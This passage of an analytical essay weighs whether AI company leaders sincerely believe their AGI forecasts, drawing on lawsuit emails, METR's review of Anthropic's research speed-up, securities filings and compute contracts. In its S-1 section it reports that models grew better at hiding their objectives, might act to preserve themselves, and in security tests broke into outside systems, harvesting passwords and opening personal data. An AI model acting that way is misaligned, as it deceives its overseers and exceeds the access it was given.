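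Between 63 and 83 percent of ExxonMobil's projections were consistent with what happened, depending on the measure. Their average warming was 0.20°C per decade, compared with 0.19°C for 18 independent projections by university and government scientists. Supran and colleagues gave each projection a skill score, on which 100 percent is perfect and anything below zero is worse than assuming no warming. ExxonMobil's projections averaged 67 percent and the independent ones 69 percent. The company's public statements were very different from its projections.

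| Subject | Company scientists | Company leaders and publications |
|---|---|---|
| Climate models | Their own models averaged 72 to 75 percent for skill | "Sheer speculation" (1999); "not competent" (2013) |
| When people could detect human-caused warming | Around 2000, give or take five years | Too uncertain to determine the human role (2004) |
| A coming ice age | Unlikely, according to a 1977 briefing for top managers | A reason to distrust forecasters of warming (1997) |
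| How much carbon people could burn and stay below 2°C | Five studies with estimates close to today's | No known warning to investors |

An internal memo from 1988 set out a strategy to "emphasize the uncertainty" in the science. The scientists' own projections had an uncertainty of about 21 percent, and that range never included zero warming. Supran called the results the "nail-in-the-coffin" for ExxonMobil's claim that it had been falsely accused, according to the Potsdam Institute's *New study in 'Science' puts a number on what Exxon knew* (2023). He and Oreskes weren't neutral, since they had given expert help in some of the lawsuits against oil companies, but anyone can repeat the comparison with the temperature record.

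The study is better evidence about the company than about any one person in it. The scientists who wrote the memos and the chief executives who disparaged climate models were different people, often working decades apart. Exxon circulated one of the 1982 projections widely among its managers, so ignorance is a poor excuse. Still, Rex Tillerson, who called the models "not competent" in 2013, could have sincerely disagreed with Exxon's scientists. To show that a chief executive is misstating his beliefs about AI, one would need something he wrote, or something he read and accepted.

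Such a document might be an internal Anthropic plan that assumed powerful AI would arrive in 2040, or an Nvidia memo in which Huang agreed that his chips could help China build a dangerous weapon. No such document has become public, but Exxon's first warnings took 38 years to reach the newspapers.

### The OpenAI founders' emails and journal

The largest collection of private writing about AGI became public because of *Musk v. OpenAI*. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it about $38 million, sued the company, Altman and Brockman over its conversion from a charity into a business. A jury in Oakland heard the case in spring 2026. The lawsuit and OpenAI's public replies to it made many of the founders' emails from 2015 to 2018 public.

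In those emails, the founders treat AGI as a real prospect. In May 2015, Altman wrote to Musk that he had been thinking about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI and had concluded "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he thought, someone other than Google should do it first. Three months earlier he had published his warning that superhuman AI threatened humanity's survival, so his private and public opinions matched before he had a company to promote. In January 2016, Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, told the others that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building AI, and Musk replied "Yup."

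The clearest private statement about timing is in an email Brockman sent Musk in early 2018. He wrote that he and Sutskever were managing to convince reputable people that AGI could really happen within ten years, which would be by early 2028. That is close to his public date, since he announced "the AGI era" in September 2026. However, he was reporting on a fundraising campaign to his main donor, and he next said that these people were willing to donate and much keener to invest. The email is evidence that Brockman's forecast is old and that it was already useful for raising money when OpenAI was a charity.

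The founders did question one another's motives. In September 2017, during a struggle over who would run a proposed for-profit company, Sutskever and Brockman told Musk they feared he could end up as a dictator with sole control of AGI. In the same email, they asked Altman, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" They suspected that he wanted power or a political career, not that he thought AGI was impossible. The struggle itself suggests that the founders believed AGI was possible, since people don't usually fight over control of something they privately consider a fantasy.

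Brockman's journal caused OpenAI more trouble than the emails. Musk's lawyers obtained it through discovery, when each side in a lawsuit has to hand over documents. In one entry Brockman asked himself, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" In another he wrote that OpenAI's commitment to remaining a nonprofit would have been a lie if they converted the organization three months later. The Next Web's *Musk tried to settle the OpenAI case two days before trial* shortens this to say that he called the commitment "a lie". In January 2026 the judge refused to dismiss the case, partly because she thought the entries suggested that Brockman "intended to deceive".

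Brockman's wish for a billion dollars shows that he had a financial motive, but it doesn't show that he disbelieved in AGI. Someone who expected AGI within ten years would have had good reason to think a share of OpenAI could make him a billionaire. The entries the lawyers fought over concern money, Musk and control, and give no date for AGI. They damage Brockman's credibility more generally, because someone prepared to mislead people about OpenAI's structure might also mislead them about its technology. But the journal shows a possible gap between his private and public statements only about the structure, not about the technology.

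Lawsuits disclose only some documents, and both sides in this one selected what to show. OpenAI published emails that made Musk look greedy for control. Its lawyers complained that Musk's side had picked the journal entries from hundreds of pages of reflective writing and "staged" them to mislead. The judge also kept some messages from the jury. Two days before jury selection, Musk asked Brockman about settling, then threatened to make him and Altman "the most hated men in America". The jurors never saw this exchange because the rules of evidence exclude settlement talks.

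This selection, however, makes the lack of a contradiction more informative. Musk's lawyers wanted to show that OpenAI's leaders had used a noble mission as a pretext. An entry in which Brockman dismissed AGI as a story for donors would have been their best exhibit, and they had his journal, so it is fairly unlikely that he wrote one. We can infer little in this way about Altman's private opinions since 2018, because OpenAI has had far more money at stake since then and he has learned to expect lawsuits.

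### Huang and Amodei away from the cameras

Few internal Nvidia documents about AGI are public, so the evidence about Huang's private views comes mostly from people who have spent time with him. The journalist Stephen Witt interviewed him repeatedly for a 2023 magazine profile and for a biography, *The Thinking Machine* (2025). In the profile, Huang said that AI was no more mysterious than a microwave oven and that he had never worried about it. For the book, Witt raised the subject again by showing him a clip from the 1960s in which the science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke predicted that machines would outthink people. Huang lost his temper and shouted that he didn't care about Clarke's books, and that Nvidia was a serious company doing serious work.

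Huang's outburst did not help Nvidia, so it is some evidence that he really finds the subject ridiculous. An executive managing his image would have given Witt the calm answer about cars and crosswalks that Huang later gave reporters. But the outburst also fits motivated belief, since people often get angry when pressed on something they would rather not consider. Huang was also speaking to a biographer, which is less public than television but hardly private.

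Leaked remarks from a staff meeting give a similar impression. In November 2025, Business Insider reported that Huang was annoyed to hear that managers were telling their teams to use less AI. He told employees that he wanted AI to automate every task it could, and promised that they would still have work to do. He says the same in public. But a speech to a workforce that large was likely to leak, and he was urging his staff to use AI, as he urges customers to.

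The White House lunch of September 29, 2026 may have been the most revealing meeting for both Huang and Amodei. According to Stan, who relays a *Wall Street Journal* story, Huang and other technology executives questioned Amodei about his public warnings, and he replied that it was important to be honest. The executives had just agreed to sign a statement of principles on AI safety, which Mark Zuckerberg had drafted and Huang had helped promote to the labs. Afterwards they went outside and stood around President Trump in a show of unity.

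At that lunch, both men reportedly said in private what they say in public. Amodei had good reasons to back down. The president had called fear of AI a hoax, and the other guests included one of Amodei's chip suppliers and several of his competitors. None of them was going to buy Anthropic's shares because its warnings were frightening. If the warnings were only marketing, he could have told others in the industry so, or at least promised to tone them down. Huang repeated to Amodei the complaint he had been making on television.

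This should raise confidence in their sincerity only slightly. The account comes from unnamed people, any of whom might have wanted to make Amodei look isolated or principled, and The Next Web, which published Stan's article, had not verified it. A guest at a lunch with a dozen rivals is also speaking partly for effect, and would have chosen his words accordingly if he expected a leak. Even a dishonest man would probably say "It is important to be honest." The reports don't mention what Amodei said about dates, if anything.

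Private statements can also be sales pitches. In 2023, TechCrunch obtained an investor presentation in which Anthropic predicted that its future models could begin to automate large parts of the economy, and that whoever trained the best models in 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for others to catch. These predictions match what Amodei says publicly, but they were written for people deciding whether to invest, so they are almost no help in telling whether he believes them or is just trying to raise money.

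### What METR found at Anthropic

Internal data can test a claim without anyone guessing what an executive is thinking. Amodei's short timeline depends partly on AI speeding up Anthropic's own research, which outsiders long had to take on trust. In August 2026, Anthropic began giving data to METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates advanced AI models. METR spent eleven weeks on the project with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, and interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees. It accepted free use of Anthropic's models but no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

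The team relied heavily on an index that combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. The calculation compares how quickly Anthropic's scores rose in two periods:

speed-up = points gained per year since October 2025 ÷ points gained per year from March 2024 to October 2025

A speed-up of 2 means that Anthropic now makes as much progress in one year as it used to make in two. METR's estimates vary a good deal with the method.

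| Method | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Index, main analysis of Anthropic's models | 1.9 (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Index, other reasonable analyses of the same models | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Index, with models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgment, using other evidence too | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

The range is wide partly because nobody knows how the difficulty of the benchmark tasks is distributed, and several assumptions fit the data about equally well. Anthropic's progress may also have been unusually slow before October 2025, which would exaggerate the later improvement. Much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, as Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, so it may be a poor guide to messier work. Most, but not all, of METR's team agreed on a figure of about 2.

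METR was more confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speed-up. It attributed perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI, with a lot of uncertainty, and thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. One Anthropic researcher said AI let people try experiments they would once have skipped because each took a day or two to program. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speed-up. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that AI was already accelerating work on the next generation of models. On METR's account, he was right about the direction, but AI probably contributed less when he wrote than it did by October.

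With the unreleased models included, progress since 2025 does not fit a single jump, at Mythos, on an otherwise unchanged trend. The publicly available models alone could fit that explanation, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Mowshowitz adds that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration. He asks why so many people were surprised when those with access to the secret information "were already shouting from the rooftops" about what it implied. Independent researchers looked at a lab's private data and moved toward what its chief executive had been saying in public, which is the reverse of what happened with ExxonMobil.

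Anthropic's employees also seem to believe in the acceleration, and more strongly than the evidence warrants. In informal polls on the company's internal chat in October, they estimated on average that its best model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. Earlier in the year, Anthropic reported a fourfold productivity gain from Mythos. Taken literally, a fourfold gain would mean AI helped as much as if every employee did four hours' work in each hour, including in meetings. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls a gain of that kind very unlikely.

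People are bad at judging how much AI speeds up their work. In a 2025 experiment by METR, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20 percent faster when it had made them 19 percent slower. The tools have improved enormously since, but there is little reason to think people have become better at judging them. In May 2026, METR (2026) criticized an earlier Anthropic risk report for relying on a small and loosely worded staff survey. The employees' answers are still useful evidence about sincerity. Workers who secretly thought their employer was exaggerating would not vote for 12 in a poll among colleagues, so those who did are probably enthusiasts who overestimate the effect. Motivated belief would lead to such overestimates, but so would honest misjudgment.

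METR found one gap between Anthropic's private and public statements. In its published August risk report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up research considerably, but put the speed-up at less than double. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the confidential version, in which Anthropic gave a central estimate of just under 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that exceeding 2 overall "seems plausible". METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the report's indicators, and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

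So Anthropic's published statement made its AI sound less powerful than its private one did. A company inflating its technology before a share sale would have done the opposite. But Anthropic had a reason to keep the number down, because its safety policy sets a warning threshold for AI that dramatically accelerates research. METR agreed with Anthropic in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic announced in its amended S-1 on November 10 that it had met the threshold, because of what it expected from future models. The sentence published in August was defensible, since the central estimate was below 2, but it left out the doubt that readers most needed to know about.

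Readers have to take much of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on trust. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and METR writes that the company removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic explained that the details could help other developers go faster. That is plausible, but a company protecting its lead would give the same explanation. The removals don't look like an attempt to hide weak evidence, since METR had seen the material and based its conclusions on it. METR could say where the removals mattered, but it never tried the unreleased models itself.

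Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee in Britain's House of Commons, requested the full report in November. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland refused on December 4. White (2026) wrote that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and accepted that the removals made them hard for others to verify. Byrne (2026) replied the same day, asking to see the report in confidence by December 11. A confidential reading would not help Anthropic's competitors, so the company's stated reason will be less convincing if it also refuses this request.

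### Google DeepMind's two accounts

Google DeepMind, by contrast, studied its own progress and reported no significant speed-up in October 2026, according to Decrypt. Its internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate, despite the amount of code that AI was writing. One new model, Gemini 4 Argon, had scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organizational investment. In an interview published on November 29, Koray Kavukcuoglu, who helps lead the lab, described recursive self-improvement as a major factor in its recent gains. The News International reported his comments in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*.

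Both statements could be true. Suppose a lab's researchers used to add 10 points a year to its index, but progress has become harder and they would now add only 6 without AI. If AI adds the other 4, it accounts for 40 percent of the lab's gains, yet the index rises as fast as before. Kavukcuoglu may also have had newer results than the October report covered, or may have used "self-improvement" to mean only that AI writes a lot of code.

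A less charitable explanation is that Google was addressing two audiences. Regulators are likely to read a formal report on whether AI is building itself, and a steady line will reassure them. Customers and investors are more likely to read an interview about why new versions of Gemini are arriving so quickly. But both statements were public, so they can't expose a hidden belief as ExxonMobil's memos could. The October report also counts against the idea that the labs are all promoting the same story of runaway progress to raise money. An outside reviewer would need the kind of access METR had at Anthropic to find out whether Google's index or Kavukcuoglu's remark is more accurate.

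## Securities filings and contracts

A chief executive who tells a podcaster that AGI is two years away takes little legal risk even if he doesn't believe it, but investors can sue him and his company if he says the same in the document used to sell its shares. Companies' statements to investors are therefore often better evidence of belief than their leaders' statements to reporters. But the threat of a lawsuit distorts statements to investors too, because it makes companies avoid firm predictions and warn about almost everything.

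### Liability for opinions and forecasts

Before a company first sells shares to the American public, it has to file a registration statement, usually on a form called the S-1. Under the Securities Act of 1933, buyers can sue if an important fact in the statement is wrong, or is left out in a way that misleads them, without having to show that anyone meant to deceive them. The chief executive, who has to sign the statement, is personally liable along with the directors and the banks that sell the shares, unless they can show that they took reasonable care. Investors who sue over something said in an interview generally have to prove that the speaker lied or was reckless.

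A date for AGI is an opinion. The Supreme Court explained when an opinion in a registration statement breaks the law in *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund* (2015). Omnicare supplied drugs to nursing homes and had written that it believed its contracts were legal. After the government accused it of taking kickbacks from drug makers, pension funds that had bought its shares sued. Justice Elena Kagan wrote for the Court that a sincere opinion isn't a false statement just because it turns out to be wrong. Investors can still win in three ways:

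1. They can show that the speaker didn't hold the opinion.
2. They can show that the opinion contained a false fact, such as a test score that the product never achieved.
3. They can show that the company left out important facts about how it formed the opinion or what it knew, and that a reasonable investor would have assumed otherwise. Kagan's example was a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful without having consulted a lawyer.

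Suppose Anthropic had told investors, "We believe powerful AI will arrive by 2028." The statement would be illegal if Amodei privately expected powerful AI in 2040. It might also be illegal if he believed it but left out that Anthropic's own forecasters had told him 2040. If he believed it on reasonable grounds and was wrong, investors who sued would lose. The rule therefore deters strategic statements and some careless ones, but it does little about motivated belief, in which someone looks at the evidence and talks himself into a convenient conclusion.

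In 1995 Congress gave extra protection to forecasts by public companies. A company is protected if it labels a statement as forward-looking and adds meaningful warnings, or if investors can't prove that the speaker knew it was false. Congress excluded initial public offerings, so Nvidia can use this protection but Anthropic could not use it for its S-1. Courts allow companies going public a weaker defense, under which specific warnings next to a forecast can keep it from being misleading. Anthropic's lawyers therefore had good reason to omit dates and include warnings, whatever Amodei believed.

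### What Anthropic told investors

In its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26, Anthropic wrote that it believed AI would "rapidly transform every sector of the global economy", according to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026). Anthropic expected the effects to be greater than those of industrialization, electricity, semiconductors and the internet. Narayanan and Kapoor also compare AI to electricity, but to argue that AI will take decades to spread.

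Anthropic was more specific about AI improving AI. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company told investors its models write a growing share of its code and "increasingly perform our research, including our safety research". If those models misbehave, they could weaken the safety work or damage the training of later models. *Anthropic’s IPO statement* (Carpenter, 2026), a mocking blog post, quotes a related warning that errors could carry over from one version of Claude to the next, "compounding" in ways that are hard to find or fix. Anthropic also acknowledged that its models had become better at hiding their objectives, which may make it harder for the company to measure how well it has aligned them.

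Anthropic's business depends on taking this risk. Mowshowitz (2026), a writer who follows AI risk, concludes from a close reading in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company's core plan is "closing the loop", or getting AI to improve itself, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't manage this. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that Anthropic had also signed commitments of about $895 billion by early November, nearly all for computing.

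In the best-known sentence of its S-1, Anthropic said concerns had been raised "both within our organization and by other researchers" that advanced AI without proper safeguards could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", especially if people misuse it or give it a lot of autonomy. Anthropic added that AI systems might "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention", because of mistakes in their objectives or because they were trying to preserve themselves.

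Anthropic's leaders and staff have been more direct elsewhere.

| Subject | Outside the filing | In the S-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | Amodei puts the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10 to 25 percent | People inside and outside Anthropic have raised concerns |
| AI building its successor | Co-founder Jack Clark gives it a better than 60 percent chance by the end of 2028 | Models increasingly do Anthropic's research |
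| Losing control | Self-improving AI might make it more likely | Nobody may be able to understand and control some of Anthropic's own processes |
| Safety falling behind | Amodei asks the whole industry to slow down | Capabilities may advance faster than safety measures |

Clark gave his odds in May, in an interview for Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, was blunter in September, after a colleague resigned in protest. He wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", and that he personally put the chance above 10 percent within a decade. Newport quotes the post in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*. Where Hubinger wrote "we", the S-1 refers to people who have raised concerns.

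The difference is smaller on other subjects. Amodei's January essay on powerful AI, *The Adolescence of Technology*, also has plenty of qualifications, including that stronger action should wait for stronger evidence of imminent danger. Anthropic's public article *When AI builds itself* says that full self-improvement "might increase the risks of humans losing control over AI systems". In the S-1, the company warned that relying on Claude might make its own work "difficult for any individual or group of humans to understand and control". The S-1 warning is, if anything, more alarming, because it is about Anthropic's own operations.

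### How much the warnings prove

Some people take Anthropic's S-1 as evidence that its fears are sincere, because the company repeated them in a document it could be sued over. The banks selling the shares had no obvious reason to want extinction mentioned there. The State of AI, a small news site, made a similar point about Hubinger's remarks, arguing that companies normally spend money to suppress such headlines before a share sale.

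Mowshowitz reads the filing the other way. He points out that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and mostly treats AI alignment as an ordinary engineering problem. He thinks Anthropic wanted to claim a grand mission while sounding as much like a normal company as possible, and that it played down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety.

He has a good case about the wording, but both readings face the same problem. The law punishes companies much more for optimism than for gloom. Investors sue when they lose money over a danger the company hid, but hardly anyone sues because a company exaggerated a danger and the shares then did well. So liability gives a company little reason to remove an extinction warning it doesn't believe, and some reason to include one. Once Amodei had publicly given odds of 10 to 25 percent, almost any lawyer would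 have insisted on mentioning the risk. Anthropic would therefore have printed much the same sentence whether or not it believed it, so the warning is very weak evidence of the company's sincerity.

Companies also write long risk sections by habit. Jay Ritter, a finance professor who studies new share issues, told CBS News that companies commonly list a sprawling set of risks (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). Anthropic's risk section has 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026). But Mills also reports that the risk section for Quantinuum, a quantum computing company, has 50,400 words, though few people see its computers as a threat to civilization.

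The list is also written for shareholders. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that it has little about risks to everyone else and proposes a second prospectus for the public. Even if AI caused human extinction, a shareholder's loss as an investor would be limited to the value of the shares. Anthropic comes closest to estimating the wider harm in its discussion of insurance, where it warns that the whole industry might not have enough money to cover a catastrophic AI accident.

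The specific disclosures are better evidence than the general warnings because they are statements of fact, which investigators can check and investors can sue over. Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had broken into other organizations' real computer systems during security tests. One used a password it had found to gain administrator access, then collected more passwords, changed settings and opened someone's personal information. Anthropic added that it had found no sign of the models pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks. These disclosures show that Anthropic's worry about models getting out of control has some basis in its own experience, but they don't establish that AI could kill everyone.

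The risk of liability is a stronger check on the hopeful claims, although a court would probably dismiss "transform every sector" as ordinary sales talk because it is so vague. Anthropic's claim about its own research is easier to test. If the company told investors that its models were doing more and more of the research when they were doing little, people who bought the shares would have grounds to sue. The S-1 is therefore better evidence that Anthropic believes AI is speeding up its work than that it believes AI might destroy humanity.

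### The threshold Anthropic met by expectation

Within fifteen days, Anthropic twice revised what it told investors about AI accelerating progress. The revisions concern a threshold in its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which sets out how the company will manage catastrophic risks. One way to meet the threshold is for AI to help double the pace of progress, and employees getting twice as much done wouldn't be enough.

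*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares the three versions of the filing. On October 26 Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On November 2 it added that it had already failed to notice one in time in the past. Rijo found that this version also added that Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 10 Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". It also removed a sentence saying that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

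The policy allows for this, because the threshold covers a doubling that Anthropic will "observe or expect". Including expectations is sensible because benchmarks measure finished models, so by the time they show a faster trend, the research that caused it is months old. In a document published the day before about its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic wrote that it didn't think the model met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the research is heading.

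Fear of liability probably explains some of the changes. In 2021 a federal appeals court let investors sue Google's parent company for describing a security problem as only a possibility when it had already found one. A lawyer who knew that case would have wanted Anthropic to change "we may not notice" to "we have failed to notice". The *Omnicare* rule also gave Anthropic a reason to make the later change. If Anthropic was itself forecasting a doubling, it could have misled investors by telling them only that no current model had crossed the line. METR had also estimated about a doubling in an assessment published on November 5, which made the subject harder to leave out.

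If the lawyers did force the disclosure, someone at Anthropic must have produced forecasts serious enough to worry them, which is fairly good evidence that the company believes what it says about acceleration. The disclosure also doesn't look much like an advertisement, because Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom, and a company trying to excite investors could have made one. Meeting the threshold also creates work for Anthropic, which plans to record critical AI development, use AI to watch for dangerous behavior by both staff and models, and test its models' alignment systematically. But it can still skip the most demanding measures, which it recommends for the whole industry but says it can't commit to following alone.

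A suspicious reader can still point out that Anthropic's claim that its AI will soon double the company's rate of progress is attractive to investors nine days before the shares start trading. Outsiders can't check the claim because Anthropic has kept its forecasts for future models confidential, and Zinner notes that the filing doesn't identify those models or give the size or timing of the acceleration. If the acceleration never comes, Anthropic will have been wrong but won't have broken the law, provided it believed what it wrote.

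Anthropic still sold 980 million shares at $83 each, raising $81.3 billion, according to Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026). The shares closed 17 percent higher on November 19, their first day of trading.

### What Nvidia tells its shareholders

Nvidia is much more cautious in its filings than Huang is in interviews. Huang tells his suppliers to build more because he can sell it all. But in its annual report for the year that ended in January 2025, Nvidia warned shareholders that it has to order parts long before it knows how many chips customers will want, and that wrong guesses had cost it money before. It also disclosed that three direct customers accounted for about a third of its revenue.

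Nvidia's filings show the same caution about OpenAI. In September 2025 the two companies announced a plan for Nvidia to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI. Two months later, Nvidia told shareholders in a quarterly report that there was no assurance it would reach a final agreement. By the following April, Patel was citing reports of an investment of up to $30 billion, so the quarterly report had been a better guide to the deal than the announcement.

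Nvidia's warnings about AI itself mostly concern lawsuits, slower adoption and harm to the company's reputation. Nvidia told shareholders that AI raises social and ethical problems, and that products with unintended consequences could damage its brand. The annual report contains no equivalent of Anthropic's warning about humanity. It also lists concerns that others will misuse AI, chiefly because such concerns had already led governments to restrict Nvidia's products and might do so again.

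Nvidia's omission of an AI catastrophe from its listed risks matches what Huang says in public. It is also weak evidence that he means it, because the company's lawyers list even remote risks. A more mundane explanation is that Nvidia sells chips, and its lawyers expect the victims of an AI catastrophe to sue whoever ran the model.

Export controls have cost Nvidia money. China, including Hong Kong, accounted for about $17 billion of its revenue in that financial year, or 13 percent, and Nvidia told shareholders that the controls had already harmed its competitive position. Huang's complaints about the controls are consistent with the filings, but the filings can't show whether the controls make the United States safer.

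Musk and Altman have given more definite dates for advanced AI than Huang, so their companies' filings would be a harder test. SpaceX, which now includes Musk's AI business, went public in June, and OpenAI is expected to follow next year, according to Michael Parekh's newsletter on Anthropic's S-1. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) raised the question in September of how OpenAI's lawyers would word the risk of extinction. It will be at least as interesting to see whether they include Altman's date of 2030 in the filing.

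### The AGI clause between Microsoft and OpenAI

Contracts can reveal more than filings because each side has to decide what a claim is worth. They can also give a company a financial reason to make the claim. The agreements between OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest early investor, did both.

When Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI limited Microsoft's license to pre-AGI technology, and OpenAI's board would decide when AGI had arrived. A charity controlled OpenAI at the time, and it didn't want one company to own something so powerful.

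The Information, a technology news site, reported in December 2024 that Microsoft and OpenAI had agreed on a financial definition of AGI. OpenAI would reach it when its systems were capable of earning the maximum profits it owed its earliest investors, about $100 billion. OpenAI was losing billions of dollars a year at the time. Under this definition, an advertising system that could earn enough might count as AGI, while a less profitable model that matched every living scientist would not.

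The clause gave the two companies opposite incentives. OpenAI could escape obligations by declaring AGI, while Microsoft stood to lose access to the most valuable technology it had paid for. In February 2025 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, called companies' announcements of their own AGI milestones "nonsensical benchmark hacking". He may well have been right, but he also had the most to lose from such an announcement. Altman's statements fit OpenAI's incentive less well. His confident statement in January 2025 about building AGI could have strengthened his position in negotiations with Microsoft, but he played the term down that August, while they were still negotiating.

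The companies changed the terms in October 2025 and again in April 2026.

| Agreement | Who decides that AGI has arrived | What the decision changes |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | OpenAI's board | Microsoft's license doesn't cover AGI |
| 2023, as reported | A test based on about $100 billion of potential profit | Microsoft's access to later technology |
| October 2025 | OpenAI declares it and an independent panel of experts has to agree | OpenAI stops sharing revenue with Microsoft, which also loses its rights to confidential research methods |
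| April 2026 | No decision needed for the revenue share | Payments run until 2030 whatever the technology does, up to a cap |

Under the October 2025 terms, Microsoft kept its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including models built after AGI. Its rights to the research methods would end in 2030 at the latest. That Microsoft bargained for rights after AGI is some evidence that it took the possibility seriously. The terms don't show when Microsoft expected AGI, since a careful company will make small concessions to cover even an unlikely event.

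The revenue share gave OpenAI a financial reason to want AGI sooner. OpenAI reportedly paid Microsoft 20 percent of its revenue, and the payments would have ended once an expert panel confirmed AGI. With revenue of $20 billion a year, confirmation one year earlier would have saved OpenAI about $4 billion. The panel was there to stop OpenAI from ending the payments by declaring AGI itself, although the experts would still have had to agree on what AGI was.

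After the April 2026 change, declaring AGI could no longer free OpenAI from its payments to Microsoft, so that motive can't explain Brockman's announcement of "the AGI era" in September. However, Amazon had agreed in February 2026 to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, with $35 billion of it depending on conditions. The Information reported that these could include OpenAI selling shares to the public or reaching AGI. If the AGI condition still applied in September, OpenAI had another very large financial reason to say that AGI had arrived. But Brockman said only that he "personally" thought so and named no test, so it seems unlikely that he was trying to secure the $35 billion.

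## What the companies buy, build and invest in

A company will buy all the compute it can afford whether it expects powerful AI within two years or only a long and profitable boom, so the size of an order is poor evidence of its chief executive's timeline. The terms of the order are usually better evidence. An executive who expects AGI soon should pay extra for chips that arrive early, use many of them for research and worry little about what the company will owe in 2040. One who expects a boom should care more about matching each contract to reliable customers. In either case, cash reserves and exit clauses show how much the executive fears being wrong.

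### Anthropic's orders

Anthropic's amended S-1 of November 10 listed $900.9 billion in purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Mowshowitz and Forlini both used the original October filing. Mowshowitz got roughly $800 billion, and Forlini's *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026) gave $542 billion to $567 billion. The totals differ partly because Anthropic kept signing contracts and partly because they include different leases.

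The payment dates matter more than the total. Anthropic owes $70.7 billion in the twelve months from the end of September 2026, and a cumulative $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. Nearly all the rest is due between 2031 and 2045.

Anthropic could almost pay the bill to 2030 without growing. By Mowshowitz's count, it had $131 billion on hand, out of $141 billion it had ever raised. The November share sale brought in about $79 billion more before fees, based on the figures Anthropic (2026) published when it set the price. Its third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, or about $67 billion a year. If revenue stayed at that level until the end of 2030, Anthropic would take in about $286 billion more, for a total of about $496 billion. After the bill, that would leave about $44 billion for four years of salaries and everything else, which isn't enough. Anthropic therefore needs to grow, but it doesn't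 need the trillions that a "country of geniuses" ought to earn, so someone who thought AI was merely a very good business could have signed these contracts.

They are still risky. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic must pay for much of this capacity whether or not it uses it, while many of its own customers can leave with little or no notice. Anthropic must pay at least $276.2 billion to Google, Amazon and Microsoft alone, according to Sean (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, though it pays only as they deliver the capacity.

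Anthropic has more freedom with its other spending commitments. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, Amended*, counts $213.8 billion of commitments that depend on a supplier's financing, buildings or permits, or that come with a right to terminate. Anthropic expects to spend only $4.3 billion of that before October 2027.

In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, but either side could end the deal on 90 days' notice, according to SpaceX's S-1 as quoted in Willison (2026). After later deals the payments could reach about $3.1 billion a month. Cape Fear Advisors found that notice can begin in January 2027 for one agreement and in March for the other.

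Anthropic told the White House that powerful AI could arrive around early 2027. A company sure of that date would hardly want Elon Musk, who runs a rival lab, to be able to take away so much compute then. But Anthropic was short of capacity, so it may have accepted the contract clause allowing this because Musk insisted on it.

### Amodei's reason for not buying more

In early 2026 Patel asked Amodei why he was buying less compute than some of his competitors if he expected a country of geniuses within one to three years. Amodei answered that he was confident about the technology but much less confident about the revenue. He put the chance of such AI within ten years at 95 percent or more, and had a "50/50" hunch that it would take only one or two years, or perhaps three. He thought trillions of dollars in revenue might take another year or two after the AI arrived, or even five, though he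 doubted it would take that long.

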